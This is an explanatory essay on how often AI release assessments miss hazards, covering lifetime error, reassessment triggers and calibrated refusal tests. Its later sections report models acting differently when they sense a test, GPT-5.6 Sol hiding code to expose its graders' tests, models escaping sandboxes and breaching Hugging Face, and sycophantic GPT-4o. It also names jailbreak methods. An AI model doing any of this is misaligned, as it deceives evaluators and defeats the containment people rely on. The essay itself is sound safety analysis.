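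The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Safe policy improvement uses the same fallback, but here it came after the release. The previous version may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and described the earlier version only as more balanced.

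Whether the update was a false pass depends on what the assessment was meant to detect. OpenAI's safety checks before launch concentrated on harm by malicious users, and problems like sycophancy didn't normally block a release. But the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, so by those rules the update was a false pass. Some testers had noticed a problem and OpenAI released the model anyway, so sensitivity has to describe the whole release decision and not only the tests.

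The rollback limited the damage but didn't reduce lifetime error, which counts whether a false pass ever happened. OpenAI could limit the damage because it ran the model on its own computers and could switch everyone back, and because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a common fault would soon attract complaints. If the model had instead sometimes helped a skilled attacker, the attacker would have had good reason not to report it.

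Anthropic also withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after release. A US directive issued on 12 June 2026 required it to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which testers had attacked for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic argued that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, so it is disputed whether Fable 5 was a false pass.

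Access returned on 1 July. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic had added a filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and requests that Fable 5 blocks go to the older Opus 4.8. The company can therefore use an earlier model for a single request while keeping the newer one in use.

Other misses can't be undone this way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can release a better version and take down the original files, but it can't delete other people's copies or stop them from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

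Harm can also continue after a developer withdraws a model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how the updated GPT-4o endorsed harmful statements, and restoring the earlier version couldn't undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed. A flaw could also pass to later models, because OpenAI trains new versions partly on example responses from existing ones. Nothing in the company's account suggests that this happened with the sycophantic update.

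Suppose each release has the earlier 0.6% chance of a false pass, and the developer finds each false pass and withdraws the version after three further releases on average. The expected number of hazardous versions in use at any time is then 0.006 × 3 = 0.018, however long the series runs. If the developer publishes the weights and cannot withdraw them, the expected number in circulation keeps growing and reaches 0.3 after 50 releases. The lifetime error, the chance of at least one false pass in 50 releases, is 26% in both cases.

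Counting releases also leaves out how long a hazardous version stays in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the chance of an AI catastrophe with two rates, one for rapid jumps in capability and one for running systems at a given level of capability. During a pause, the first stops, while the second continues but falls as safety research progresses. The paper's baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without any slowdown, with half of the accumulated risk from each source. Under this assumed split, either source alone would give a 50% chance. A developer that stopped releasing new versions would add no more false passes, but a hazardous version it had already released could still harm people.

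### What holds without an error rate?

No developer knows the values of π and *s* for its own releases. Some statements about lifetime error are true whatever they are.

Lifetime error never falls as the developer adds releases, because any series with a false pass among its first 10 releases also has one among its first 11. It is at least as large as the highest chance of a false pass at any single release, and at most the sum of those chances across all releases. The upper limit follows from the same inequality that Thomas used to correct the bound for repeated policy improvement.

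For 50 releases, each with a 0.6% chance of a false pass, lifetime error is therefore between 0.6% and 30%, depending on how much the false passes coincide. If they are independent, it is 26%, which is close to the upper end because two false passes in one series would be rare.

These statements concern the probability as estimated before the first release. Later evidence can change that estimate. If the evidence somehow confirmed that the first 20 versions had no hazard, the chance of a false pass among the other 30 would be about 17%, assuming independence.

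## How many chances to miss a hazard does a release series contain?

The figures for 50 releases assume that releases can be counted. In practice, a developer changes its models, and the products around them, more often than it announces a new model. Some of those changes could introduce a hazard that the last assessment didn't cover.

A change counts toward lifetime error if it could introduce such a hazard, whether or not anyone tests for it. A developer that decides a change is too small to test has also judged it safe enough to release. Skipping the assessment sets the sensitivity *s* in π(1 − *s*) to zero, so the change adds its full π to the lifetime error. An untested update with a 0.6% chance of a hazard therefore adds as much as each tested release in the earlier example of 50 releases.

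### Changes that could introduce a hazard

New names are the easiest to count, but updates under old names, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, also produce new versions.

Developers also make smaller models from larger ones. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, and quantization stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. The resulting model is usually less capable than the original, so a new dangerous capability is unlikely. But it may also be less reliable, as the hypothesis-testing agent was after its switch to the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

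A version that was safe enough can also become hazardous without any change to its parameters, if the developer loosens a filter, rewrites the model's standing instructions or connects it to a new tool. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of testing how well a model can use tools to order ingredients for a biological weapon over the internet. OpenAI has also treated some products as releases in their own right. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, among the launches with published safety findings.

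Widening access to a model can also add a chance to miss a hazard. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to open the model to all approved customers in the same access tier over the following weeks, and it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them that day. If a model was judged safe enough partly because few people could use it, widening access is a new decision that can be wrong. Otherwise, widening access only exposes more people to any mistake OpenAI had already made.

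Customers can fine-tune some models, and each fine-tune is a new version. OpenAI lists allowing fine-tuning as a change that can call for an assessment, but does not list each customer's fine-tune, so one decision covers all the models customers make. This can work if testers also fine-tune the model as an attacker would, which OpenAI's framework suggests for models whose weights the company will release.

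Some hazards do harm before any release decision. By August 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions similar incidents at other leading developers, whose models escaped safeguards and sandboxes (isolated test environments) during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the breach made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training. Accordingly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, has separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

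Lifetime error should include models that only staff use, as well as public releases. Successive stages of the same version add much less to lifetime error, because a hazard in that version is present at every stage and each later stage gives the developer another chance to notice it.

### Which changes trigger a new assessment?

Under their own rules, developers reassess only some of these changes. The table compares three documents: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

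| Change | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's framework for legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public model | Separate risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed | Assessment of every frontier model | Report on each model that the law covers |
| More training of an existing model | Same rule as for a new model | Assessment if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Updated report if capabilities change materially |
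| Smaller model made from a larger one | Same rule as for a new model | Usually no extra measures if the larger model was below the High threshold | No separate rule |
| New tools, safeguards or access | Noteworthy changes to safeguards go into a later report | Assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Updated report if new uses materially increase risk |
| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Assessment of agents that substantially advance the frontier | Applies in some cases |
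| Time passing | Report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | Periodic deeper tests | Decision every six months on whether to update the report for the most capable models |

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but its fuller Risk Reports come out on a schedule, and it usually analyses similar models together. Whether a model needs a separate analysis between reports depends on its capability. Claude Haiku 5.5 would not have needed one under version 3.4, because Anthropic judged it weaker than several models it had already analysed. Capability is a poorer guide to harmful tendencies, but Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 for those anyway.

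Anthropic's older rules came closer to a fixed schedule. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after six months of post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better methods. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic found led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

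Doing fewer assessments can be safer if each one is more sensitive. Suppose a developer releases two large updates in a year, each with a 2% chance of introducing a hazard, and two small ones, each with a 0.5% chance. If hurried teams assess all four at 50% sensitivity, the expected number of missed hazards is 0.025. If they assess only the large updates, but at 90% sensitivity, the expected number falls to 0.014, even though the small updates are released untested. The advantage disappears if the developer is wrong about which updates are small.

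OpenAI's rules for incremental updates have this problem. An update needs an assessment if its capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount, but finding that out requires tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which would help to spot such increases, but it doesn't commit to running them every time.

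The chance of catching a hazard is therefore the chance that OpenAI recognises the update as needing an assessment, multiplied by the chance that the assessment catches the hazard. If these were 80% and 70%, the overall sensitivity would be 56%. A 2% chance of a hazard would then give a 0.88% chance of a false pass, compared with 0.6% if every hazardous update were assessed.

The legal duties still leave much to the developer's judgment. OpenAI will consider updating the EU report every six months, but not if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code of practice. The second exception could apply often to a company that releases a new model every few weeks, although the newer model would need its own report. The same document is the framework that California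 law requires OpenAI to publish and follow, so OpenAI's own wording determines part of what the law enforces.

These triggers may soon change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### How often does one developer release?

OpenAI released at least nine model versions between the start of August and 17 November 2026, each with its own public record of a safety assessment.

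| Versions | Assessment on the public record |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, August versions | New assessment under the Preparedness Framework |
| GPT-6 Astra | Repeated cybersecurity evaluations, Critical rating, outside alignment tests |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | One safety document for both |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical rating in cybersecurity, release to vetted customers only |
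| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | One system card, with tests by OpenAI and several outside groups |

The amount of testing varied between releases. OpenAI based its first Critical rating, for Astra, on repeated evaluations, while it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and slower work such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI divided testing this way partly because it was deploying better models more often.

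Nine versions in three and a half months is about 31 a year. If each version independently has the invented 0.6% probability of a false pass, lifetime error over one year would be about 17%. Alternatively, one could count the six rows of the table, treating each pair of models as one chance to miss a hazard. This assumes that the two models share their hazards and that the tests make the same mistakes about both. Counting this way gives about 21 chances a year and a lifetime error of about 12%.

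The true rate over a whole year could be lower, because these months included the start of a new generation of models. It could also be much higher, because the list leaves out models that only staff used and changes to instructions, filters and tools. The list also can't show how many changes went out without an assessment, since it omits any change with no public record.

### Many tests or many candidates

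A single release decision can also contain more than one chance of a false pass, depending on how the developer reaches it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes requiring one candidate to pass many tests from the similar-looking case of trying many candidates until one passes.

Their procedure compares an updated model with the one in use on several slices, such as languages or groups of customers. An update counts as harmful if its average score on any slice falls by more than a set tolerance. The same reasoning would apply to safety criteria if one slice measured, say, how reliably a model refuses requests for weapons help.

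Suppose a candidate must pass 32 tests, and each has at most a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is harmful on its slice. A harmful candidate then has at most a 5% chance of being released, even if the tests' errors are related. The chances don't add up as they do over 32 releases, because a harmful candidate is harmful on at least one slice and must pass the test for that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 31 tests can only block it.

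Zhang and colleagues checked this with simulated scores. They used a non-inferiority test, which releases an update only if the data show, at the chosen confidence, that any loss is within the tolerance. Each slice had 512 examples. The loss was just beyond the tolerance on one slice, and the others were safe. The test released the harmful candidate in 2.9% of 20,000 trials with one slice and in 2.6% with 32 slices.

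Safe candidates fail more often as slices are added because they must pass the test on every slice. A candidate that was safe on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the 5% limit by the number of slices. This wasn't needed to stay within the limit, and with 32 slices the safe candidate never passed in 20,000 trials. With four times as many examples per slice and without the division, it passed essentially every time.

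The argument holds only if evaluators have a calibrated test for the hazard. For example, more tests of the kind that OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update would not have caught its sycophancy.

Testing more candidates raises the chance of releasing a harmful one. In a second simulation, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 candidates, all slightly harmful, and gave each a test with a 5% limit. When any candidate that passed could be released, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates, for a limit of 0.05% each, reduced this to 3.0%. The 97.5% figure fits the formula for independent rounds if each candidate had about a 3.6% chance of passing, since 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰ is about 97.5%.

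The candidates' scores were independent in this simulation, but checkpoints from one training run tend to share flaws, which would usually make the uncorrected figure lower. The correction is valid either way. Two other methods also kept to the 5% limit. In one, the developer tests candidates in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. In the other, it chooses one candidate using separate data and tests only that one, as Thomas and colleagues do in safe policy improvement.

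AI developers face a version of this problem when they change a model that failed an assessment and test it again. Suppose an assessment misses a hazard 30% of the time, the developer's fixes don't work, and each new assessment errs independently. The hazardous model then has a 51% chance of passing within two attempts and a 66% chance within three. A fix that removes the hazard avoids the problem, but the developer relies on the test to know whether the fix worked. Under the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, a failure ends the attempt, the old model stays in use, and a repaired candidate needs new test data. Anyone who counts releases from public announcements can't see how many attempts came before each one.

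A release series is like a search through many candidates, except that every version that passes goes into use. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their guarantee covers only one attempt, and that repeated releases need a total error limit, divided among them in advance.

### Releasing unless harm appears

The same simulations also included a rule that released an update unless a test found statistically significant harm on some slice. This rule released the harmful candidate almost every time.

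| Slices | Release unless the test finds harm | Release only if the non-inferiority test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% |

When data are few or noisy, it is hard to prove that an update is either harmful or safe, so the first rule allows its release and the second blocks it. A developer could therefore satisfy the first rule by running a small test.

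Checking more slices made the first rule even weaker because of the correction for multiple tests. When a test looks for harm on 32 slices, some harmless ones will look harmful by chance. To limit these false alarms, Zhang and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by the number of slices, so with 32 slices a result counted as harm only if it had less than about a 0.16% chance of arising by luck. The correction also required much stronger evidence to flag the one slice that really was harmful. The other slices were clearly safe and almost never triggered an alarm, so they did not make up for the reduced chance of catching the harmful one.

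The harm in this simulation was only 0.002 beyond the tolerance, so a failure to find it is unsurprising, but the rule can miss larger harms too. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true loss is 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and is measured with a standard error of 0.10. Releasing unless harm appears lets the update through 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test lets it through less than 0.1% of the time.

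The stricter rule needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updates with a tolerance of three percentage points for each digit. All ten attempts failed, although the proposed models were slightly more accurate on average than the old ones. With about 36 test examples per digit, a model would have needed to improve by about 38 points to pass. Shrinking the margin of error to three points would alone have taken about 6,700 examples per digit. Zhang and colleagues used a conservative bound, and other tests might need fewer examples, but a trial with a few dozen human novices provides far less data than this.

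Companies do put the burden of proof on safety in some of their rules. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. Such a case can be hard to make. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It didn't rely on that judgement alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

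Developers' rules often require a reason to reassess a model. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. It is unlikely to find such a reason if nobody examines the model closely. The rule takes little effort to follow, and most of these models are probably no more dangerous than their originals. But the less a developer tests its small updates, the fewer it will send for a full assessment, so its count of release decisions can fall without reducing the number of chances to miss a hazard.

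## What does a pass say about one version?

Zhang and colleagues could hold harmful releases to 5% because their test was calibrated, meaning its stated chance of a false pass was a true upper bound on how often hazardous versions pass it. Frontier model developers rarely give such a figure for their assessments. A simple refusal test can have one, and calculating it helps show where a full safety assessment falls short.

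### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers send a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses all of them. Let *p* be the share of such requests that it would help with. If the requests are independent trials, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

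A developer could build a calibrated test on this by defining a hazardous version as one that helps with at least 1% of such requests and releasing a version only after 299 clean answers. Hazardous versions would then pass less than 5% of the time.

The same test is nearly useless for rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% gives 520 clean answers 59% of the time, and a model with a failure rate of 0.05% does so 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the result is no evidence at all. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put a 44% chance on the higher one after seeing a perfect score.

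The same 520 prompts work well for detecting a failure rate of 1%, because a clean result would be very unlikely at that rate. If the same person were choosing between 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would lower their probability for 1% from 50% to about 7%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 answers are all clean | Likelihood ratio, compared with half that rate | Prompts needed to cut the chance of a clean result to 5% |
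|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 299,572 |

Repeated attempts make even a rate of 0.1% matter, since 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should allow the release only if those odds fall to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean answers when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

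These numbers assume independent prompts, but real test sets contain many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Safe policy improvement requires a bound that is exact or conservative, and the rule of three meets that condition only if the tester corrects for such families. Few developers publish enough information to make this correction. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials, and none that described the dependence between trials.

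Expert red-teaming yields even fewer trials. Someone who sends a model 100 probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial. One failed attack can be strong evidence if the method usually works on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones. With invented success rates of 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the failed campaign gives very little evidence, even though the attacker is just as good at breaking unsafe models. A reader therefore needs the developer to report how often its red team succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

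Safe policy improvement also requires the developer to finalize the candidate without using its test data. According to thezvi, who quotes the system card, OpenAI adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after its tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models. A developer can repair faults that testing reveals, but the 5% limit no longer applies if it retests the repaired model on the same prompts.

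### Test prompts and real requests

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. In the advertising example, the test data came from real visitors, but safety testers mostly write their own requests or have a model write them.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This difference isn't a fault in itself, because the real queries came from ordinary use and the test sets are supposed to imitate attackers. It is unknown whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

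Without an assumption linking the requests in the test to those in use, a clean result sets no limit on failures in use. A model might refuse every harmful request in English but comply in another language, and testing only in English would never reveal this. Published attacks have bypassed refusals by translating a request, encoding it, putting it in the past tense or framing it as role play.

Attackers also adapt to the model, trying one approach after another until something works, whereas visitors to a website don't study its advertising policy to defeat it. The requests that a new version will face therefore depend on its weak points, so even a complete record of past attacks on its predecessor would be an imperfect guide to them.

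A test's result also depends on its format. According to an Anthropic research post summarised in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, scores can change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions, and single-prompt tests can miss a user who escalates gradually. In Anthropic's own single-message tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

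OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model tests it under conditions closer to actual use. Williams and colleagues found that replay predicted the new rate better than assuming the old one for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. The method is much weaker for rare failures and for skilled attackers, who seldom appear in normal traffic.

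### Models that recognise a test

Even perfectly realistic requests would not be enough if the model suspected a test and behaved differently as a result. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural tests by March 2026. Later that year, researchers tried to measure the size of this effect.

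*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examines whether six models obeyed warnings they came across during long tasks. It compares a safety test with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 23% of real ones.

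The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

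If this were the usual pattern, awareness would mostly produce false alarms. A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the opposite. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model did so in 34% of attempts. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

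The blogger did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. The result also seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement of a test changed nothing. But the two experiments used different companies' models and different tasks. The blogger's line also named what the benchmark measured, so it may have hinted at the objective.

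An effect of this size would invalidate the calibrated test described above. Suppose a version does something harmful in 1% of real cases, but awareness reduces this about fivefold, to 0.2%, during testing. The chance of 299 clean results is then 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%, while the developer believes it is below 5%. Nobody has shown that harmful help with weapons would fall by the same factor, so the example shows only how far off the stated error rate could be. More test cases of the same kind would help a little, but the developer can't tell how many it needs without knowing the factor.

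The correction factor from an earlier version can't be reused either. In the blogger's experiment, the correction would have been 4 percentage points based on Fable 5.1 and 27 based on its successor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a reason to expect such changes. It says more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and made-up data, so a test environment that fooled one generation may look artificial to the next.

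Evaluation awareness has been rising in both companies' latest models. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's models, the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to something it did: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

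This makes some good results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may behave better, or it may more often have guessed that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, even though its share of test-aware transcripts was close to Mythos 5.1's, so test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also drew on other evidence, including outside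 tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

A low score on a test of ability can also reflect weak elicitation. Testers can reduce refusals, one cause of this, by using a variant of the model with less safety training, as Anthropic did when it tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign. But testers can't show that a better prompt, or further training by an attacker, wouldn't get better results from the model. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, therefore describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and criticise companies for treating them as an upper bound.

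### When the scoring rule sets the result

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

When METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

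| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair, but the model might have succeeded without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with reaching the goal, which may be all that an attacker cares about, though a trick that fools METR's marking system may be no use elsewhere. Leaving such attempts out avoids judging them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

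Suppose a company's policy required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual scoring rule, even if the company used the upper end of the confidence interval, but not under the other two rules. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks the model solved, but not for the choice of scoring rule, which here changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Safe policy improvement likewise requires defining the reward before computing a bound on it.

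METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence, but one purpose of a safety assessment is to detect models that depart from the trend, and the trend itself is least useful for that.

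### Verdicts by judgement

Many threshold decisions have no pass mark, so experts gather the results and decide. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had contributed to the verdict on Mythos 5.1.

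The evidence on Mythos 5.2 included scientific exercises by expert teams, whose results thezvi quotes from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged how novel its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2. The blogger agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer.

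The same card's verdict on AI research is more open to dispute. Anthropic had reached a reassuring verdict on Opus 5.5 partly because its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. A few days before thezvi's post on Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate was for a newer internal model that the blogger considers reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. The blogger therefore rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous AI. Two careful assessors could easily reach opposite verdicts because the estimate is so close to 2 and its range is so wide.

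OpenAI's latest determinations also rest on judgement. It decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. This is cautious, but people still have to agree on how much evidence would rule it out, and the phrase "cannot rule this out" does not imply a specific probability.

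Weather forecasters combine models with their own judgement, and their stated chances of rain can match how often it rains because they can check thousands of forecasts against the weather. The people who decide whether a model meets CB-2 have made only a few such decisions and seldom learn whether one was wrong. Safe policy improvement can't be applied to a verdict that a model "falls short" of replacing an expert, because the method needs a defined quantity that is recorded in every case, and no such quantity has been defined or recorded for that verdict.

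Collman and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about advanced AI, wanted companies to state probabilities even if these were guesses. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities or accounted adequately for false negatives. Several of those documents have since changed. Collman and colleagues argued that outsiders could criticise a stated guess and the company could revise it, as NASA does with its published estimates of catastrophic failure. Such a guess would not make a test calibrated, because nothing ensures that it is an upper bound, but it would let outsiders calculate what the company's own beliefs imply for a series of 50 releases.

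### What caution adds

Even if a test's error rate is unknown, a pass makes a hazard less likely whenever hazardous versions pass less often than harmless ones. In the invented table of 100 versions, 20% had a hazard before testing, and about 5% of those that passed still had one. If the test's sensitivity is unknown, nobody can say how far the chance falls. The tests are often better at ranking models than at predicting how they will behave. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the test than in real use, but OpenAI notes that those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

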